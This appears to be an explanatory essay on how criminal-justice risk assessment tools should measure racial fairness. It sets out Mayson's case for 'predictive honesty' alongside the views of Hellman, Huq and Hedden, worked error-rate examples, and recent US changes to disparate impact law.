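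The answer may also depend on who uses the tool. In the Tennessee Law Review, Alice Xiang considers government bodies under affirmative action case law, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored method, and private companies under the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact. Courts and pretrial agencies fall under the stricter affirmative action test. Using race to make each person's estimate more accurate and using a different cutoff for each race both involve a racial classification, but the first is easier to defend under that test because it at least aims to treat people of equal risk equally.

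### Changes since 2019

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, made both harder to defend. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the decision's description of ending all government-imposed racial discrimination as a "core purpose" of the Equal Protection Clause. The case did not concern risk tools and gives courts no way to choose among the output measures, so Huq's point about them still holds. It favors colorblindness on the input side and adds legal risk to the single-threshold rule if the estimates behind the threshold use race.

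The next changes affected output measures. An executive order of 23 April 2025 made enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority for federal agencies, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. On 10 December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Department of Transportation (2026) later did the same.

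Title VI matters more than Title VII for risk assessment because it applies to state and local agencies that take federal funds, as National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) explains. The loss of disparate impact liability changes less in practice than it sounds, because private citizens had been unable to sue under those regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and enforcement already depended on the government. But a county whose tool fails statistical parity now has less reason to fear a federal investigation on that ground. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, so race-specific cutoffs are as legally risky as before. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule is in tension with the attorney general's guidance of July 2025, which advised recipients to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

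In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the 1978 hiring guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, unequal results should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and an employer can justify a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. A failure of statistical parity would then matter mainly as evidence of disparate treatment. The office also says plaintiffs must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Algorithms may make that easier. Kim and Eisler (2026) observe that an algorithm's practices are specified and its outputs reproducible (this Kim is not Pauline Kim).

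The opinion's broadest claim is that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On this view, a designer who drops an input to narrow a racial gap commits disparate treatment, even though the tool never uses race. Mayson's two families would still be statistically distinct, but trying to equalize an output could break the law whatever method the designer used. The claim rests partly on a dissent by Justice Alito, so it is not settled law.

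The opinion also does not bind courts. Employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for its review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In its agenda, the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but it appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

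If the rescission goes through, the EEOC will no longer endorse the four-fifths rule, though its plan lets other agencies keep using the guidelines. Title VII will not change. The EEOC says it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule has only been guidance on when a gap is large enough to investigate.

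## Which measures Mayson says a risk tool should meet

American law does not specify which measure of equality a risk tool should meet, so Mayson makes her own case. She opposes "algorithmic affirmative action", her term for adjusting a tool so that racial groups have equal false-positive rates, equal false-negative rates or equal shares of people flagged. She wants tools to report risk as accurately as they can for every group, and courts to address racial inequality through how they respond to that risk. Her objections to equal error rates are both practical, about who bears the errors, and conceptual, about what a risk estimate is for.

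### Who bears the errors

Equal error rates do not produce equal numbers of errors. A tool that misses half of the new arrests in each group will miss more in the group with more new arrests. Mayson illustrates this in an appendix, using base rates from Berk's *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments* and a hypothetical tool with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 80% for both groups.

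| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest for a violent crime | 140 | 40 |
| No such arrest | 860 | 960 |
| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 86 | 96 |
| New arrests missed (80%) | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |
| New arrests correctly predicted | 28 | 8 |

The tool wrongly flags slightly fewer Black juveniles than white juveniles but fails to predict many more of their new arrests. If most violence is between people of the same race, Black communities suffer most of the violence that the tool misses. They also gain more from its correct predictions, but not enough to offset the greater harm from its errors. If each correct prediction counts as one crime prevented and is subtracted from the errors, the net harm is 170 for the Black group and 120 for the white group.

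This result depends on treating a false alarm and a missed arrest as equally bad. If a false alarm counts k times as much as a missed arrest, the burden of errors is 86k + 112 for the Black group and 96k + 32 for the white group. The two burdens are equal when k is 8, and the white group bears more when k is higher. Subtracting the crimes prevented lowers this threshold to 6.

People have defended weights on both sides of that point. Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, cites William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. She takes it to mean that a false positive matters ten times as much as a false negative in criminal law. With that weight, the white group's burden is slightly heavier (992 against 972). The officials in Philadelphia's domestic-violence pilot chose the reverse ratio, which makes the Black group's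 burden almost three times the white group's. The right weight depends on what happens to the people flagged, since months in jail are a much greater harm than a weekly check-in.

Mayson worries that equalizing error rates could leave Black communities worse off than before, but her example also gives no figures for the same tool before the adjustment. The nearest comparison is the model that Berk trained only for overall accuracy. It flagged 33% of Black juveniles and had a false-positive rate of 28% for them, which implies about 241 false alarms and 51 missed arrests per 1,000, or 292 errors. Mayson's imaginary tool makes 198. Counting errors alone, her tool would be worse for Black juveniles only if a missed arrest mattered more than about two and a half times as much as a false alarm. If crimes prevented count too, the threshold is about 1.3 times. The comparison is rough, because Berk's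 model flagged almost three times as many Black juveniles as Mayson's tool, but it shows that figures from before the adjustment could change the conclusion.

Mayson claims only that equal error rates might increase the burden on Black communities, and that there is no reason to expect them to distribute it better than other measures would. Her example supports that modest claim. In a second version, she assumes lower false-negative rates and twice as many Black as white juveniles in the system. The Black group then has fewer errors per person than the white group but nearly twice as many in total. Unequal group sizes would have a similar effect under any measure, including those she prefers. They count against equal error rates only if equalizing the rates makes the tool less accurate, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated for Broward County.

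### Same risk or same outcome?

Mayson's conceptual objection would apply even if equalizing error rates had no drawbacks. Equality, she argues, means treating like cases alike, and what makes two cases alike depends on the purpose of the decision. Two job applicants with the same skill and experience may be alike even if they prefer different ice cream flavors. A risk assessment exists to state a person's statistical risk, so two people with the same risk are alike for that purpose and should get the same score, which is the single-threshold rule.

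Requiring equal error rates instead means treating people as alike if they have the same outcome, either a new arrest or none. But nobody knows the outcomes when the tool makes its estimate, and nobody could if chance plays any part in people's lives. Mayson concludes that a prediction cannot be based on outcomes.

To equalize error rates, a tool might have to label white defendants high risk starting at a 15% chance of a new arrest, and Black defendants only starting at 25%. A man with a 20% chance would then be high risk if he were white but not if he were Black. Mayson accepts that deciding where high risk begins may require a value judgment, but says the same degree of risk cannot be both high and low. She also questions whether every false positive is a mistake. If ten people each have a 60% risk, about four of them will not be arrested again, even though the estimate was right for all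 ten.

She makes a parallel argument against statistical parity, which treats whole racial groups as the like cases and requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, regardless of its members' risks. To readers who might welcome an equality rule that undermines crime prediction, Mayson answers that a jurisdiction that wants to abandon prediction should do so openly. Otherwise it would be doing what she calls "race-specific risk sorting" under the name of risk assessment.

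The point about unknown outcomes is weaker than it first seems, because nobody can check predictive parity until the follow-up period is over either. But predictive parity groups people by their scores, which a judge has at the time of the decision, while error rates group them by what happened later.

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a separate argument against requiring equal error rates in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines that everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and that a lottery then sends each person to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the coin as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels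 imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share whose coin lands heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each person. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, even though the base rates are equal. The only one it satisfies is calibration within groups, because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance in either room. Hedden thinks fairness probably requires calibration, since otherwise the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups, but he doubts that calibration is enough.

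Hedden acknowledges that race differs from a randomly assigned room, because race affects people's lives and has been a basis for oppression. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. His example shows that fairness does not always require equal error rates. Someone could still argue that fairness requires equal error rates between groups with a history of oppression, but they would need to explain why that history is a reason to change the predictions instead of the decisions.

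### What to believe and what to do

Hellman's main reply to defenders of predictive parity is that an accurate belief is not enough to decide what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit him in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one. The evidence is the same, but a wrongful conviction is much worse than a mistaken award of damages. With predictive parity, a judge can know how far to believe a score without knowing the defendant's race. But Hellman argues that fairness usually concerns how people are treated, which depends on the kinds of mistakes a tool makes and how much harm they do.

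She proposes comparing each group's ratio of false-positive rate to false-negative rate. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if someone decided that wrongly flagging a Black defendant mattered less than wrongly flagging a white one. Hellman warns that this is misleading, because the same standard can produce different ratios when the groups' risks differ.

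Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. The data may be biased, or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. For example, if victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them turns a wrong done to them into a reason to keep them in prison. Mayson also wants people to ask what causes unequal results, and both would let a tool use race to make its estimates more accurate. But Mayson counts predictive parity as a requirement of equality, while Hellman thinks it is poorly suited to measuring fairness.

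Huq asks whether a policy harms a minority group more than it benefits that group. He rejects both ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures as tests of racial equity. Both focus on false positives, but detention can harm a person's family and neighborhood even when the prediction was correct. Huq cites research that associates the imprisonment of Black parents with a 49% increase in infant mortality, with no parallel increase among white families.

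For serious crimes, Huq thinks the direct harms and benefits are much larger than these wider harms, so the same cutoff will usually work for everyone. For less serious crimes, the wider harms, which he argues fall more heavily on Black communities, may be about as large as the direct effects. A higher cutoff for Black defendants may then be necessary.

Huq's test can support the cutoffs that Mayson rejects. Suppose preventing a crime does 100 units of good, and detaining a person does 15 units of harm if he is white and 25 if he is Black, because detaining a Black person does more harm to others. Detention then does more good than harm above a 15% risk for white defendants and above a 25% risk for Black defendants. Under the test, if both defendants have a 20% risk, the white defendant should be detained and the Black one released. This is not a contradiction, because the tool's estimate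 is 20% for both and the cutoffs concern only how to respond to it.

Mayson says that her proposal and Huq's are not necessarily inconsistent, since his concerns allocating coercion and hers concerns measuring risk. Her conceptual argument therefore rules out race-specific labels only where a label does nothing but describe risk. In practice, a label such as "high risk" can also work as a recommendation, which makes it harder to separate measuring risk from allocating coercion. Huq's approach has problems too, because someone would have to put numbers on the harm to families, and race-specific cutoffs might be unconstitutional.

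Because measuring differs from allocating, Mayson does not extend her requirements to every algorithm. Tools that allocate loans, housing or school places may have distributional goals, so other measures of equality may suit them better. She also suggests that algorithms for calculating lost earnings in wrongful-death cases should perhaps not reproduce existing patterns of pay.

### Predictive honesty

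Mayson sets out three requirements for tools that only measure risk, which together she calls "predictive honesty". A tool should use a single threshold, have predictive parity for every score as far as that threshold allows, and have the same AUC for each racial group. A tool that meets these requirements will still have unequal error rates when base rates differ, and it may need race-conscious design to meet them.

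A single threshold does not guarantee predictive parity when a risk class is broad. Mayson mentions a class covering everyone with a risk between 20% and 99%. If a larger share of one group's members in that class are near the top of the range, the label means a higher average risk for that group. The same thing happens in Hedden's coin example, where the algorithm uses one cutoff for both rooms but its heads predictions are correct 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B.

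Predictive parity can also hold when a tool uses different risk thresholds for different groups. Suppose a tool flags everyone in one group, half of whom have a 30% risk and half a 50% risk. In the other group, it flags people with a 40% risk but not those with a 30% risk. The average risk of flagged people is 40% in both groups, but people with a 30% risk are flagged only in the first. Reporting each person's probability instead of a broad label would avoid both problems, provided the probabilities were accurate for each group.

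Equal AUC is harder to defend as a requirement. Like error rates, the AUC groups people by outcome. Hedden's algorithm would fail this requirement too. His counts give an AUC of 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B, because the coins in room B are all close to even and their flips are harder to predict.

Mayson has good reason to want a tool that is equally useful for every group. A low AUC for one group may reveal poor data that someone could improve. But if the people in one group are harder to tell apart, a designer might be able to equalize the AUCs only by making the other group's estimates worse.

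### When arrests are a poor guide to crime

A tool could meet all three requirements and still mislead a court about crime, because none of them corrects for any distortion that uneven policing causes in the arrest record. Equalizing the tool's outputs could correct the distortion if someone knew its size, but Mayson says hardly anyone ever does. She would have tools stop predicting "any arrest", partly because the average arrest is for something too minor to be much evidence of danger.

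Mayson has argued for predicting violent crime instead, but admits this may not solve the problem. Violent crime is rare, so it is hard to predict. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded in 2018 that it could not predict future violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Arrests for violence may also be skewed, for instance if white communities report domestic violence less often.

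Mayson says that data cannot justify state coercion if they do not fairly represent serious crime, whether an algorithm or a judge makes the prediction. This limit is much stricter than the three requirements. It is also difficult to apply, because a court could rarely use a risk tool if it required proof that the data were sound, and would rarely have to stop using one if it required proof that they were distorted.

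### Help instead of detention

Mayson's acceptance of unequal false-positive rates is easier to understand given her view of how courts should respond to risk. She argues that a judgment of risk, unlike a judgment of blame, cannot by itself justify punishment. She also thinks the risks that current tools measure come largely from disadvantage, so detaining people for being high risk adds to the conditions that made them high risk.

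Mayson proposes that people the tool flags should usually get help with things like housing, work, medical treatment or restoring a suspended driver's license. Someone flagged by mistake would then receive help instead of losing their liberty. A higher false-positive rate among Black defendants would matter less, and she says it could even be "an asset". She would still allow detention for a few people who pose an acute threat.

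False negatives matter more under this approach, because the people the tool misses go without help. COMPAS had a higher false-negative rate for white defendants, so a support program that relied on its labels would miss a larger share of the white defendants who were going to be arrested again.

Mayson's most detailed example is Supervision to Aid Reentry, a federal court program in eastern Pennsylvania for people leaving prison with a medium-to-high risk of violent reoffending. Judges ask participants what they need, and a team helps them find housing, jobs and treatment. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people who were not enrolled. The difference is large, but people who enroll may be more motivated than those who do not. The program can also punish participants who break its conditions, so its help is partly coercive.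 Mayson discloses that she volunteered with the program as a law clerk.

Mayson acknowledges that there is little evidence about which measures reduce an individual's risk, but argues that support is as promising as electronic monitoring. She also describes a discouraging precedent from policing called "focused deterrence", in which police are supposed to offer support to the people most likely to be involved in violence, while threatening them with harsher punishment if they offend. In practice the support tends to disappear, and early evidence from Chicago suggested that people there did not receive it.

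In *Racializing Algorithms*, Jessica Eaglin describes scholars and activists who question whether risk assessments will reduce incarceration and punitive surveillance. Some of them want to abolish the tools. In a later essay on the tenth anniversary of the Ferguson uprisings, Eaglin warns against focusing on particular technologies while neglecting the legal and social structures that sustain racial inequality. Mayson is also concerned about those structures, but thinks algorithms can help reveal where the structures cause harm.

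Ngozi Okidegbe's objection is about who controls the tools. She argues in Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023) that marginalized communities should help shape these algorithms and oversee their use. Without that, she says, nobody can call the effort a racial justice project. Predictive honesty doesn't require such involvement. A tool could meet all three of Mayson's requirements and courts could still use its scores to detain people.
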